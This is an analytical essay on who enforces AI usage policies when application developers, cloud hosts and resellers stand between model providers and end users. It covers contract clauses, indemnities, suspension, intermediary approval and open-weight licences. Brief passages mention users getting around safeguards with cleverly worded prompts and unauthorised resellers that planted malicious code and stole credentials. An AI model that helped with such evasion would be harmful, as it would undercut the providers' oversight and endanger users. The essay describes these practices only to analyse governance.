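# Who enforces AI usage policies when developers stand between model providers and users

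## The parties, the rules and the steps of enforcement

Most companies that make AI models publish rules on what people may use them for. If someone breaks those rules in ChatGPT, OpenAI can close their account because it runs the product itself. But much AI use happens in products built by other companies, such as a homework helper or a bank's customer-service assistant. These products send each user's words to a model and show the answer under their own brand, so the company that made the model often doesn't know who the users are. When one of those users breaks the rules, each company involved could reasonably assume that another is responsible for noticing and acting.

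### The chain from model to user

The *model provider* is the company that trains a model, decides what it should refuse, and sells access to it through an API, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An API is the interface through which another company's software sends requests and receives the model's output. The *application developer* is a company or person who builds a product on someone else's model and offers it to others. The developer decides who may sign up, whether to ask their age, and what standing instructions (the "system prompt") go to the model with each message. The *end user* decides what to type and what to do with the answer, and usually has no account with the model provider.

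Other companies can operate between the model provider and the application developer. A *cloud host*, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, runs a model provider's models on its own infrastructure and sells access to them, so the application developer's account is with the cloud host. A *model-access intermediary* is a gateway or reseller that passes requests straight to a model instead of using the model to power a product of its own. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, requires intermediaries to get OpenAI's prior approval, but an application doesn't need approval merely because a model powers its features.

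Real chains are more complicated than a model provider, a developer and a user. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists six roles, including suppliers of data and of computing power, and notes that one firm can hold several. The EU AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers (described in *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). These categories don't correspond exactly to provider, developer and user.

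Nobody in the chain sees all of it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limited view that each company has beyond its own contractual partners. For example, several organisations in a chain can each add instructions to the system prompt, and according to *Position is Power* (2025) each can see only its own. That is probably too strong for a model provider that runs its own API, since its servers receive the application developer's instructions with every request, but it seems right for companies further down the chain. If the model starts treating one group of people worse than another, a company that sees only its own instructions can't tell whether the cause is those instructions, someone else's or the combination. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users understand best what they are using the system for, but may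 know nothing of limitations that arose further up the chain.

### What a usage policy is

A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, lists the uses that a model provider prohibits or allows only under certain conditions. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a survey of 30 such policies, describes them as legally binding. Companies write them into their terms of service or model licences and reserve the right to punish violations, for instance by limiting a user's queries or banning the account.

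Some rules are flat prohibitions, such as OpenAI's ban on using its services for academic dishonesty. Others permit a use on conditions. OpenAI lets companies build tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence, but only if a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a company may use Anthropic's model, Claude, to grade an exam that determines admission or graduation, but a qualified person with the authority to change the grade must review it, and the student must be told that AI helped produce it. Multiple-choice tests are exempt. Anthropic also requires every consumer-facing chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface.

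Only the application developer can comply with that last rule, because only it controls the interface. Yet Anthropic applies the whole policy to anyone who submits inputs, including customers who come through cloud hosts or resellers, and end users of other companies' products. Many of those end users have presumably never heard of the policy. In practice, it reaches them mostly through the pass-through term, a contract clause that makes a customer responsible for its own users' compliance.

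Klyman distinguishes a usage policy, which sets rules for users, from what he calls a model behaviour policy, which governs what the model itself will do. A company puts a behaviour policy into effect by training the model to refuse certain requests, or by running a classifier, an automated system that scores requests or outputs for signs of a violation. The two policies overlap only in part. Many companies train their models to be polite but don't forbid users to generate rude text, and Anthropic states that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation. A model can also help with something the usage policy forbids. For example, it can grade an entrance essay when no teacher will review the grade, because it can't detect whether a review will happen.

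A usage policy is a company's own set of rules, not law. Just over 40 of the 127 kinds of prohibited use in Klyman's survey concern content that may be illegal. Most of the rest are uses a company has chosen not to allow, and it can make exceptions. OpenAI grants them case by case to particular partners, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers. Someone who breaks a usage policy without breaking the law risks losing access, or perhaps a contract claim, but not prosecution. Both companies say that following their rules doesn't excuse anyone from following the law. Governments have sometimes made enforcement compulsory. Klyman cites China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which oblige companies to act against illegal use with warnings, limits on functions or suspension of service. The voluntary commitments that American companies made to the White House went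 only as far as reporting which uses are appropriate and which aren't.

### A tutoring app and the five steps

Suppose, using invented figures, that a small company runs a tutoring app with 50,000 users, some of them minors. The app sends a million requests a day to a model, or twenty per user, and the company pays the model provider $2,000 a month, or about $67 a day. If one request in 100,000 broke a rule, there would be ten breaches a day, and the provider would take in less than seven dollars for each, which would pay for very little of a trained reviewer's time.

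Enforcement has five steps: setting the rule, detecting a breach, deciding on it, imposing a sanction and repairing the harm. Suppose for now that the model provider is OpenAI. A fifteen-year-old working on algebra problems asks the tutor for a plan to eat almost nothing for a week, and the tutor provides one.

*Setting the rule.* OpenAI prohibits using its services to promote unhealthy dieting to minors. The tutoring company could set a stricter rule by confining the tutor to school subjects. If the company bought its access through a cloud host, the host's acceptable use policy would also apply. Klyman notes that hosts' policies don't perfectly match those of the providers whose models they carry.

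*Detecting a breach.* A classifier at OpenAI might well identify the request as one about extreme dieting, but the rule depends on the user's age, which a question about food doesn't reliably reveal. The tutoring company may know the pupil's age if it asked at sign-up, but it may have no classifier. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that some safeguards should be placed at the level of the model because this stops prohibited content more reliably than asking every application developer to build overlapping protections. The argument is persuasive for content that is dangerous whoever asks for it, such as instructions for a nerve agent, but weaker where the same answer would be acceptable for one user and harmful for another.

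Someone then has to decide whether this was a breach, and whose. The pupil asked, the tutoring company gave a minor access to the tutor, and OpenAI's model failed to refuse. The wording of the rule fits the company better than the child. OpenAI has the final say on its own policy, though customers who think it has made a mistake can appeal to OpenAI. The tutoring company decides whether the pupil broke the app's own rules.

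*Imposing a sanction.* Model providers have a range of penalties. Anthropic's run from a warning through throttling and limits to suspension and termination. These penalties most naturally apply to the account holder, which here is the tutoring company. Suspending the company over one conversation would cut off all 50,000 users. But the company can restrict the one pupil's account, which the model provider usually cannot do.

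*Repairing the harm.* None of those penalties helps the pupil. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm. Prevention comes before it occurs, recourse halts it, repair corrects it, and reparation compensates for it. The tutoring company can halt the harm by ending the conversation and perhaps contacting a parent. OpenAI can change the model so that the next pupil doesn't get the same answer. A court may have to decide on compensation.

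Who enforces the policy therefore depends on both the step and the rule. If a user asked the tutor to write ransomware, the model provider could in principle detect, judge and block the request without help. The provider could do very little alone to enforce the rule on exam grading, because the breach is a teacher's failure to read something, which happens outside the model. A step may also have no one to carry it out. If OpenAI doesn't know the pupil's age and the tutoring company doesn't read its own logs, no one is in a position to apply a rule that depends on age.

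### What a 2024 survey found, and what has changed

Klyman's survey describes these policies as of April 2024, when he last updated the list. He read each of the 30 policies line by line and recorded every distinct use that it prohibited, which produced the 127 categories. Anthropic's policy named 69 of them, OpenAI's and Cohere's named 46 each, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi named 6. Twenty-six policies prohibited disinformation and 26 prohibited harassment, the most for any category, while 21 prohibited child sexual abuse material and other harm to children. Klyman took the prominence of disinformation as a sign that some companies respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm.

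Only four of the 30 companies explicitly prohibited content that promotes eating disorders. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, but both now explicitly prohibit it. In 2024, the fifteen-year-old's request would have fallen under a vaguer rule, if any.

Klyman was pessimistic about enforcement, and several of his reasons concern the companies between model providers and users. Amazon's cloud business distributed models from seven companies at the time. Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60 percent of the 127 categories (counting two policies as agreeing when both list a use or both omit it), so Amazon would have had to enforce several quite different sets of rules on one platform. It could instead have applied the strictest rule in each category to every model, but that would have forbidden things that most of its suppliers allowed. Klyman found little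 evidence that cloud hosts were using the tools available to enforce other companies' policies. In an April 2024 post with the same title as his paper, he adds a difficulty specific to APIs, which is that a model provider has to worry about bulk violations and whole services that violate its policy by design, as well as individual bad prompts.

Users could also get around technical safeguards with cleverly worded prompts. Companies that had released a model for anyone to download and run had few ways to monitor how it was used.

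Klyman's other objection is that usage policies unfairly move responsibility from the company to the user, who is often badly placed to carry it. He argues that this may be acceptable for someone who sets out to spread self-harm content, but hardly for a person in distress who turns to a model for help. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from the standpoint of a consumer in the EU. They found that users alone were still responsible for keeping outputs within the company's norms, although the companies gave them no information about how the model works and no control over it. Strict enforcement has drawbacks too. It requires close monitoring of what people type, and, in Klyman's example, a blanket ban on drug-related content could obstruct social services that work to reduce the harm of drug use.

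Around the time of the survey, companies were becoming more open about enforcement. In 2023, only three of ten leading companies disclosed how they enforced their policies. By May 2024, ten of fourteen gave at least some high-level detail, and Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Overall transparency scores have since fallen. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the same Stanford-led project, gave 13 companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though it had also changed most of its questions and some of the companies. Two of its five questions on usage policies covered who may use a company's models and for what, and all 13 companies disclosed both. The other three covered how the company enforces its policy, how often it does so, and how the rules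 vary by region. Only Anthropic scored on all three. Seven companies, including OpenAI, scored on at most one, so none of the seven can have adequately disclosed both how it enforces its policy and how often.

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. These figures cover only accounts with Anthropic, which the pupils in a tutoring app don't have. The companies themselves also know little about use further down the chain. IBM and Writer, two of the most transparent companies in the index, disclosed that they lack information from the businesses that deploy their models about how much people use them and for what. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) drew on more than 150 sources to assess 13 organisations, and rated progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate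 among the leaders and limited among the rest. Model providers do report child sexual abuse material, but the public still cannot tell how common other kinds of misuse are.

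## How contracts pass the rules down

A model provider can make a developer responsible for its users, even if the provider knows little about them, through the contract the developer accepts when it opens an API account, usually by clicking a button. The tutoring company would accept either OpenAI's *Services Agreement* or Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Under both, the developer agrees to follow the usage policy, takes responsibility for its users, accepts that it can lose access, and promises to pay if certain lawsuits follow.

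The current version of OpenAI's Services Agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) already made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and barred them from letting end users break OpenAI's policies. Clauses 3.2 and 3.3 of the Services Agreement now serve the same purpose. Their wording in the May 2025 version is identical to the wording OpenAI agreed to for US federal buyers in April 2026.

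### Answering for other people's prompts

Each contract incorporates the usage policy by reference instead of listing the prohibited uses itself. A short clause makes that separate document part of the contract, so breaking the policy also breaks the contract. Anthropic does this in clause D.2, which allows the customer "and its Users" to use the service only in compliance with the usage policy, the list of supported countries and the terms for particular services.

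A provider can change its usage policy after a developer signs up. Anthropic's changes to its terms take effect 30 days after it posts them. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement, updates generally don't apply to an order form that both sides signed before OpenAI announced the change. A large customer that signed a one-year order in March 2026 may therefore still be under the usage policy that OpenAI replaced in November. The order form also prevails over the usage policy if the two conflict, so a customer can use it to record a negotiated exception. A small company that orders through a web page gets neither advantage.

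The next clause makes the developer responsible for what happens on its account. OpenAI's clause 3.2 expressly includes the activities of people who use the customer's application. Anthropic's clause D.5 makes the customer responsible for "all activity under its account". Both clauses apply regardless of what the developer knew, and neither makes an exception for stolen credentials, though both companies want prompt notice of a theft. Under the contract, the tutoring company is responsible for the fifteen-year-old's request for a starvation diet.

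OpenAI's clause 3.3 adds a duty for customers to supervise their users. The customer "will not, and will not permit End Users to" use the service in a way that violates the law or OpenAI's policies. The clause also forbids customers to let minors use the service without a parent's or guardian's consent, so the tutoring company needs a way to obtain that consent.

The agreement doesn't define "permit", so it is unclear how much it requires of the customer. A company that reads a complaint about a pupil and does nothing has surely permitted the next violation. A company that never looks at its logs could argue that it can't permit something it doesn't know about, while OpenAI could reply that choosing not to look is a way of permitting it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which rank above the main agreement in a conflict, use a stricter word. The customer must "ensure" that end users use the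 API only in accordance with the technical documentation, but this duty doesn't cover the usage policy as a whole.

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover business use of the Grok models developed by xAI, make the customer liable for "all acts and omissions" of its end users. The customer must also have legally enforceable terms with every end user that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as SpaceXSI's own terms do. This requirement was looser in xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* of April 2025, under which a developer's user terms had to be "substantially consistent" with xAI's and at least as protective.

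### Questions and suspension

A model provider that suspects a violation often needs the developer's help to find out what happened. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. SpaceXSI's customers must report a suspected breach promptly, help investigate it and supply relevant logs on request. They must also cut off an offending user if SpaceXSI reasonably asks them to. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no equivalent general duty to answer questions about use.

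This clause could matter a great deal to the tutoring company. Anthropic might see a cluster of requests about extreme dieting and ask whether they came from one pupil or forty. If the company can answer, Anthropic has a reason to leave the other pupils alone. If the company keeps no records that separate one pupil from another, it can't answer, even if it cooperates fully.

Providers also reserve the right to suspend customers. Under clause I.3, Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer "or any User" is violating the usage policy, so one pupil's conduct could in principle get the whole company suspended. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes. OpenAI's equivalent clause refers to violations by the customer, which include permitting a user's violation. SpaceXSI normally gives a customer at least two business days to fix a problem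 before suspending the service, except in urgent, illegal or repeated cases.

### Who pays when someone sues

A suspended developer loses its product, but it can lose much more through the indemnity, which is its promise to bear the model provider's costs if a third party brings a claim. Each contract also caps each side's liability to the other at the fees the developer paid over twelve months (SpaceXSI also counts fees still payable), but lifts the cap for certain kinds of liability.

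| Model provider | Third-party claims the developer must cover | Developer liabilities outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (May 2025 version) | Claims related to a breach of the agreement, to the developer's application, or to inputs and outputs | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, unpaid fees |
| Anthropic | Claims related to inputs, or to use that violates the usage policy or certain other restrictions | Indemnities |
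| SpaceXSI | Claims, including those by end users, related to unauthorised use, the developer's application or several other matters | All of OpenAI's exceptions, plus compliance with the acceptable use policy, confidentiality and intellectual property |

Anthropic's indemnity covers claims about inputs, but otherwise applies only when someone has broken the rules. OpenAI's and SpaceXSI's also cover claims related to the developer's application, even if no one broke a rule.

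Suppose the fifteen-year-old follows the diet plan and ends up in hospital, and the parents sue OpenAI and win $500,000. The claim relates to the tutoring company's application, so OpenAI can ask the company to pay the $500,000 plus OpenAI's legal fees. The company pays $2,000 a month for the model, which caps its liability at $24,000, but the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. The $500,000 alone would equal nearly 21 years of fees.

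If the parents sue the tutoring company instead, it can't pass the cost on to the model provider in the same way. The three model providers indemnify their customers against claims over intellectual property, such as an allegation that the model's output copies someone's book, but not against claims that the output injured someone. The company could argue that OpenAI broke the contract, but OpenAI promises little beyond a service that works as its documentation describes. Even if the argument succeeded, the company would normally recover at most $24,000 and bear the other $476,000 itself. The liability cap applies to both parties, but it mostly protects the model provider because it limits the provider's largest likely debt and not the developer's.

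Even the protection for intellectual property has exclusions that a developer could easily trigger. OpenAI withdraws it if the developer or its users disabled, ignored or didn't use relevant safety features, or if the claim concerns output that the developer modified or combined with other companies' products. Anthropic has a similar exclusion for combinations. Every application combines a model with other software, so coverage depends heavily on whether the combination caused the alleged infringement.

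The developer's indemnity has exclusions too. Under Anthropic's clause K.3, neither side has to cover a claim to the extent that it arises from the other side's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. If an arbitrator traced two-fifths of the pupil's $500,000 claim to a violation of law by Anthropic, the tutoring company would owe $300,000. Parents in such a case would probably allege that the model was negligently designed or defective. The contract doesn't settle whether negligence counts as a "violation of law", so the two companies' lawyers would argue about it. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no comparable exclusion in the customer's indemnity. Outside the contract, statutes and case law may limit how far any company can shift its own fault onto someone else.

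The cap does limit what the developer owes for the model provider's own losses, such as the cost of investigating a breach. OpenAI can claim indirect losses, including lost profits, if a customer breaks clause 3.3, but the total still can't normally exceed twelve months of fees. SpaceXSI lifts the cap when a customer fails to comply with the acceptable use policy. The same violation could therefore cost the tutoring company up to $24,000 under OpenAI's contract and an unlimited amount under SpaceXSI's, even if no third party sued.

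OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes over their contracts to arbitration, which is usually private. Even if model providers pursue developers under these clauses, the public may not find out.

### What a small firm's promise is worth

An indemnity gives the model provider a right to be paid back by the other company, but it doesn't change what the injured person is owed. That right is worth only as much as the other company can pay. If the tutoring company has $60,000 in the bank and no insurance, OpenAI would still owe the parents $500,000 and could recover at most $60,000. The tutoring company would go bankrupt, and its 50,000 users would lose their tutor. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement doesn't require customers to carry insurance, so it doesn't guarantee that they can pay.

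Limited funds also weaken the indemnity as an incentive for developers to be careful, which could be seen as its main purpose. Suppose a $1,000 age check would lower the chance of a $500,000 claim by one percentage point. The check is well worth buying because it would prevent $5,000 of expected harm. But a company that can lose only $60,000 saves just $600 in expectation, so it won't buy the check if it considers only its own money. An owner who cares about the pupils or the company's survival may buy it anyway, but not because of the indemnity.

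The customers with enough money to make an indemnity worth collecting are also the best placed to refuse one. OpenAI's agreement for federal buyers omits the customer's indemnity. OpenAI also gave up the right to suspend federal customers merely for violating its policies, though it can still suspend them for legal requirements and security emergencies. These customers still have a duty not to permit violations, but OpenAI has much weaker means of enforcing it. The agreement shows that OpenAI will sell its models without the indemnity, but it isn't clear evidence of bargaining power, since federal agencies generally can't lawfully make open-ended promises to pay.

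### Rules for people who never agreed to them

A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Two companies can agree to give a benefit to someone outside the contract, and the law often lets that person enforce it, but they can't impose a duty on that person.

SpaceXSI openly accepts that it has no contract with any end user and relies on the developer for everything. OpenAI's agreement gives no rights to anyone outside the contract. The pupil's parents therefore couldn't use it to sue OpenAI for failing to enforce clause 3.3, even though the clause on minors exists partly for children like theirs. They would need another legal basis for a claim.

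Anthropic's position looks different, because its usage policy "applies to" the end users of products that integrate Claude. That can't create a contractual duty for a pupil who has never dealt with Anthropic, so Anthropic couldn't sue the pupil for breach of contract. The pupil might not be able to find out that the policy exists, since a developer that discloses its chatbot is an AI doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic.

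The statement still has two practical effects. It defines the conduct for which Anthropic can act against the developer, by asking questions, suspending the account or demanding an indemnity. It also tells people what Anthropic may try to detect and block, and Anthropic can refuse to answer a prompt without anyone's agreement. Anthropic has no direct claim against the user, but for most misuse, such as a teenager asking for a diet plan, suing would be expensive and pointless.

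The developer has to fill this gap in its own terms, which the end user does accept, at least formally. The tutoring company would need rules at least as strict as the model provider's and a right to close accounts that break them. If it might have to hand over logs, it should tell users so and get any consent the law requires. Anthropic's customers must also warn users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. The company needs a way to change its rules when the model provider changes the usage policy. DataRobot (2026), which sells a platform for building AI systems, applies its AI policy to customers, free-trial users and everyone else who uses its products, and reserves the right to update the policy when restrictions on third-party products change.

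Getting users to accept such terms is easy. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined 86 widely available generative AI tools and found that all of them had terms. It cites earlier research finding that US courts consistently enforced terms that users accept by clicking "I agree", and a study in which only 0.2 percent of internet users clicked through to the terms at all. The rules can therefore bind people who have no idea what they are, which is enough for closing an account but a poor way to change anyone's behaviour.

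In most of the United States, a minor can cancel most contracts, so the tutoring company may be unable to bind a fifteen-year-old however carefully it drafts its terms. But it must guarantee to SpaceXSI that it has enforceable terms with all its end users. It could contract with parents or schools instead of with the children. If it doesn't check who signs up, it can't know whether its guarantee is true.

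A cloud host adds another contract to the chain. The developer's account is with the host, so without special wording the model provider would have no contract with the developer. Microsoft's model-specific terms for Foundry address this by naming xAI, Meta and the image-model company Black Forest Labs as third-party beneficiaries with the right to enforce their own terms. Each can therefore take action against a developer that has dealt only with Microsoft. This right depends on the developer having agreed to it, so it does not cover the people using the developer's product, who have not.

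Black Forest Labs requires an unusual amount of policing from developers. A developer must bind its users to an enforceable agreement and immediately cut off anyone who it knows, or Black Forest Labs reasonably suspects, is breaking it. The developer must also filter content or review images before distribution, and monitor its users for abuse. It must indemnify Black Forest Labs against end users' claims, and it gives up its own claims against Black Forest Labs over outputs and inadequate filtering. In effect, the developer takes on most of the enforcement and most of the financial risk.

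### When there is no service to cut off

All of these contracts ultimately rely on the model provider's control of a service. A company gives up that control when it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and run it on their own computers.

Meta's licence for Llama 4, its open-weight model family from 2025, passes its terms down in much the same way as an API contract. It incorporates an acceptable use policy, and anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the licence. If someone breaks the terms, Meta can terminate the licence, and that person must then delete the model. But Meta can't delete that person's copy itself, and it may never learn that the copy exists. If the tutoring company ran a downloaded copy of Llama, Meta would not see the pupil's request or the answer, and could not block the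 next request.

The terms that Microsoft attaches to Llama 3 and 4 in Foundry show what Meta wants from developers when it has a host to rely on. Developers must not use the models, "or allow others to use" them, for activities that risk death or bodily harm. They must also indemnify Meta against any third-party claim related to their use or distribution of the models, even if nobody broke a rule. Some terms deliberately apply only to the developer. For example, a company based in the European Union may not use Foundry to access any multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, but end users of a customer's product are exempt from this restriction. Microsoft can close a Foundry account, but to act against someone using a downloaded copy, Meta would have to find the person and go to court.

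Meta might not win a lawsuit against someone who never accepted its licence. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that model weights and outputs are largely not protected by copyright. Copyright applies even to people who have no agreement with the owner, whereas a contract generally binds only those who accepted it. A novelist can sue a stranger who copies the book without permission, and a software company can sue anyone who copies its program outside the licence, because that infringes the copyright. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, Meta has only the contract, which doesn't bind someone who got a copy from a friend without accepting the licence.

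Contract claims may fail even against people who accepted the terms, because federal copyright law may override state contract law where a contract tries to create something like a copyright. When they wrote, Henderson and Lemley found that no model creator had sought money or a court order to enforce its terms, although violations were common. Companies had only suspended some accounts, a remedy that isn't available with open weights.

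Henderson and Lemley don't think courts should step in to make these terms enforceable. They argue that many of the terms discourage good-faith research, restrict competition and create something close to copyright where none should exist. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to restrict, though they concede that this leaves model creators with fewer tools against harmful misuse. Their criticism is strongest against bans on building competing models, which protect the company that wrote them. Bans on helping people build weapons protect the public, so even an unreliable one may be better than none until a legislature acts.

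### Should the developer carry the risk?

The best argument for pass-through terms is that the developer knows its users. The tutoring company chose to serve children, earns money from doing so, and, unlike the model provider, can deal with pupils individually. If the model provider took over this work, it would have to identify everyone who uses any product built on its model, which would be expensive and bad for privacy. A developer that must pay when things go wrong has a reason to do the checks that only it can do.

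This argument is strong for rules that depend on the user or the setting, such as requiring parental consent or having a qualified person review an exam grade. It is much weaker for failures inside the model. The tutoring company didn't train the model and can't inspect it, and may have chosen it partly because OpenAI described it as safe. If the model gives a pupil a starvation diet after being told to discuss only algebra, the company might have prevented the harm with a filter, but OpenAI had a better chance of preventing it. An indemnity that covers every claim related to the application makes the developer pay for both kinds of failure. Anthropic's exclusion for its own breaches and violations of law comes closer to making each company pay for what it controlled, although it leaves the meaning of "violation" open.

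Pass-through terms also tend to shift costs down the chain. Nearly all the terms that Newman and Sawicki examined required users to indemnify the company. Users typically promise not to infringe anyone's copyright with the tool, and must compensate the company if they do, even unknowingly. Large companies have advertised that they protect customers against copyright claims, but Newman and Sawicki found no such protection in the terms for ordinary users. They call users "copyright crumple zones", after the part of a car designed to absorb a crash. Most of the terms also strictly limit what an injured user can recover. The terms were somewhat more favorable to users than those of other online services in one respect, since 51 percent required arbitration, compared with 66 percent in an earlier study of online terms across several industries.

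The argument that risk should fall on whoever knows most doesn't justify passing it to the end user. A pupil, for example, knows less about the model than the tutoring company does, and has less money than anyone else in the chain. Newman and Sawicki propose that lawmakers void certain one-sided terms. They would also consider penalties for companies that use too many of them, because even an unenforceable clause can deter people from making a claim. These changes would protect consumers but wouldn't necessarily help a small developer, which signs as a business and gets little of the protection the law gives consumers, though its position may not be very different.

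The financial clauses also leave out much of what usage policies prohibit. An indemnity applies only when a third party brings a claim, and many violations have no obvious claimant. When a student hands in an AI-written essay, or a user generates a thousand misleading political posts, there may be nobody who has a reason to sue and can also trace the text to a particular application. In those cases the developer is unlikely to have to pay an outside claim, and its main risk is losing access to the model.

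## Approval before access

The threat of losing access affects a developer mainly after something has gone wrong, but a model provider can also decide beforehand who gets access. The changelog at the end of OpenAI's usage policy shows how its approach to this has changed since 2021. The company first reviewed applications before launch, stopped doing so in November 2022, and has since introduced approval for particular models, customers and uses.

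### From reviewing products to checking identities

In early 2021, OpenAI decided which products to allow largely by type. In its February changelog, it clarified that developers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts, and in March it added detailed case-by-case requirements. Developers had to join a waitlist for the API and then get approval to launch what they had built. OpenAI (2021) ended the waitlist that November, when tens of thousands of developers were already using its platform, but kept the review. Its pre-launch form told developers to expect an approval, a refusal or further questions, typically within two business days.

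In October 2022, OpenAI began letting developers launch without waiting for an answer, as long as they had submitted their application and complied with the policy. Two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register applications at all, and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring instead. A developer in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI* quoted the company as saying it believed monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less "up-front friction".

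The claim about effectiveness is plausible for most violations, because a reviewer reads a description of what a product is supposed to do, while monitoring can show how people use it. In the tutoring example, the application would have described help with algebra and homework without mentioning a fifteen-year-old asking for a starvation diet. Review works better against a product whose whole purpose breaks the rules, if its developer describes it honestly.

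In 2025, OpenAI added a check on the customer instead of the product. Singh (2025) reported that organisations would need a government-issued ID from a supported country to use certain advanced models. One ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations would not qualify. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now allows an individual to verify only one account or organisation. Some products also require a business check, for which OpenAI may compare a company's details with registration or tax records and ask how the company plans to use the model. A customer that fails verification keeps the access it already has.

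Identity checks make it harder for a banned developer to come back under another name. They reveal nothing about the developer's users, however.

### Intermediaries and ordinary applications

OpenAI's approval rule for model-access intermediaries, in force since November 20, 2026, tries to deal with users who are one step further removed from OpenAI. It applies to any service that "enables third parties to directly access OpenAI models". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), OpenAI gives model routers and AI gateways as examples. Approved services must investigate suspected misuse, address problems, coordinate enforcement and have protections that meet OpenAI's standards. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the rule, takes coordination to mean that a user banned by one intermediary shouldn't be able to continue through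 another.

This differs from the old app review because an intermediary can't say in advance what its customers will use the model for. It can show that it is able to detect and stop misuse, so OpenAI is approving a company to do part of the enforcement.

Huxiu explains why OpenAI wants this help. An intermediary's customers often share one API key, the code that identifies an account, so OpenAI sees a single caller and may have to cut off everyone to stop one person. The tutoring company has the same problem, but its instructions and interface steer pupils towards schoolwork, while a gateway forwards whatever its customers send. Gateways also handle requests in bulk and return the model's raw output, which makes them useful to anyone collecting material to train a rival model. OpenAI clarified its restrictions on that practice in the same policy update.

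The tutoring app is clearly exempt, since no application needs approval "solely because" it integrates OpenAI's models, but other products are harder to place.

OpenRouter, a gateway that offers more than 300 models through one interface, is clearly an intermediary. But its *Terms of Service Enterprise* also lets customers bring their own API keys. A customer who brings an OpenAI key already has an OpenAI account, and OpenAI can block that key without affecting anyone else. The wording of the approval requirement still seems to cover the gateway in this case, although the reason for it is weaker. Developers were already unsure in 2022 whether OpenAI allowed products that relied on users' own keys.

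Clemson University's *OpenAI API Through RLS* describes a gateway that forwards requests to OpenAI for approved users on the university's network. OpenAI's policy doesn't define "third parties", so it isn't clear whether a university's own staff and students count. If they do, Clemson needs approval and could have trouble investigating misuse, because its gateway doesn't log prompts or outputs. It could still revoke the key of a user OpenAI had identified.

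A chat app that lets people choose between GPT, Claude and other models is even harder to classify. Its developer could say that the models power the app's features, such as saved conversations. But customers may be paying mainly to talk to a model of their choice, with the app adding little. The word "solely" means that integrating a model doesn't trigger the rule by itself, but it doesn't exempt an app that also provides direct access. If the app gave users keys so that their own software could send requests, it would clearly need approval. Without such keys, both readings are reasonable, and a cautious developer would ask OpenAI before launching.

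A coding tool that lets users choose among models is probably exempt because it does more than pass messages along. It also selects relevant files, adds its own instructions and applies the model's edits. But someone could ask the coding tool for ransomware as easily as they could ask through a gateway. OpenAI's distinction depends on what a company sells, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous its users are.

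Some intermediaries may already have permission. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) states that existing agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions in them. A reseller whose contract expressly allows resale could argue that it needs no further approval.

### Resellers, proxies and regions

Anthropic also controls who may pass on access to its models. It allows access through cloud hosts and authorised resellers, and forbids anyone to resell or proxy Claude "through unauthorized means". Unauthorized means include sending other people's requests through a consumer subscription and misrepresenting which product is making the request. Customers may not give access to anyone Anthropic has banned.

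A developer may not give anyone access in violation of Anthropic's list of supported regions, so a tutoring company using Claude would have to consider where its pupils live. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), an update in force since November 12, 2026 clarifies which people and businesses the regional restrictions cover. The developer is usually better placed than Anthropic to apply them, because requests to Claude often come from the developer's servers and not from users' devices.

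Intermediaries impose their own restrictions. OpenRouter's terms of May 2026, as recorded by ConductAtlas, forbid customers from reaching restricted models through virtual private networks or proxies, which can disguise a user's location. Merge's *Vendor access* describes a gateway that withholds Anthropic's models from Free and Pro customers who joined after a cutoff date until they are granted access. This applies even to models running on Amazon Bedrock, but Enterprise customers are exempt.

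Much resale happens without permission. Huxiu describes sellers who use pools of stolen, leaked or discounted accounts to offer access at 5 to 30 percent of the official price. It cites two studies of such services. *Real Money, Fake Models* found that performance fell short of the official API by as much as 47.21 percent, and that 45.83 percent of tests failed to confirm that the service was running the model it advertised. *Your Agent Is Mine* tested 28 paid and 400 free services. Nine inserted malicious code, 17 tried to steal cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency.

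These figures show that resellers can harm their own customers, but not how often customers use resellers to break a usage policy, which is what an approval rule for intermediaries would need to reduce. Sellers who rely on stolen accounts are also unlikely to apply for approval, so OpenAI still has to find and close their accounts, as it did before the rule.

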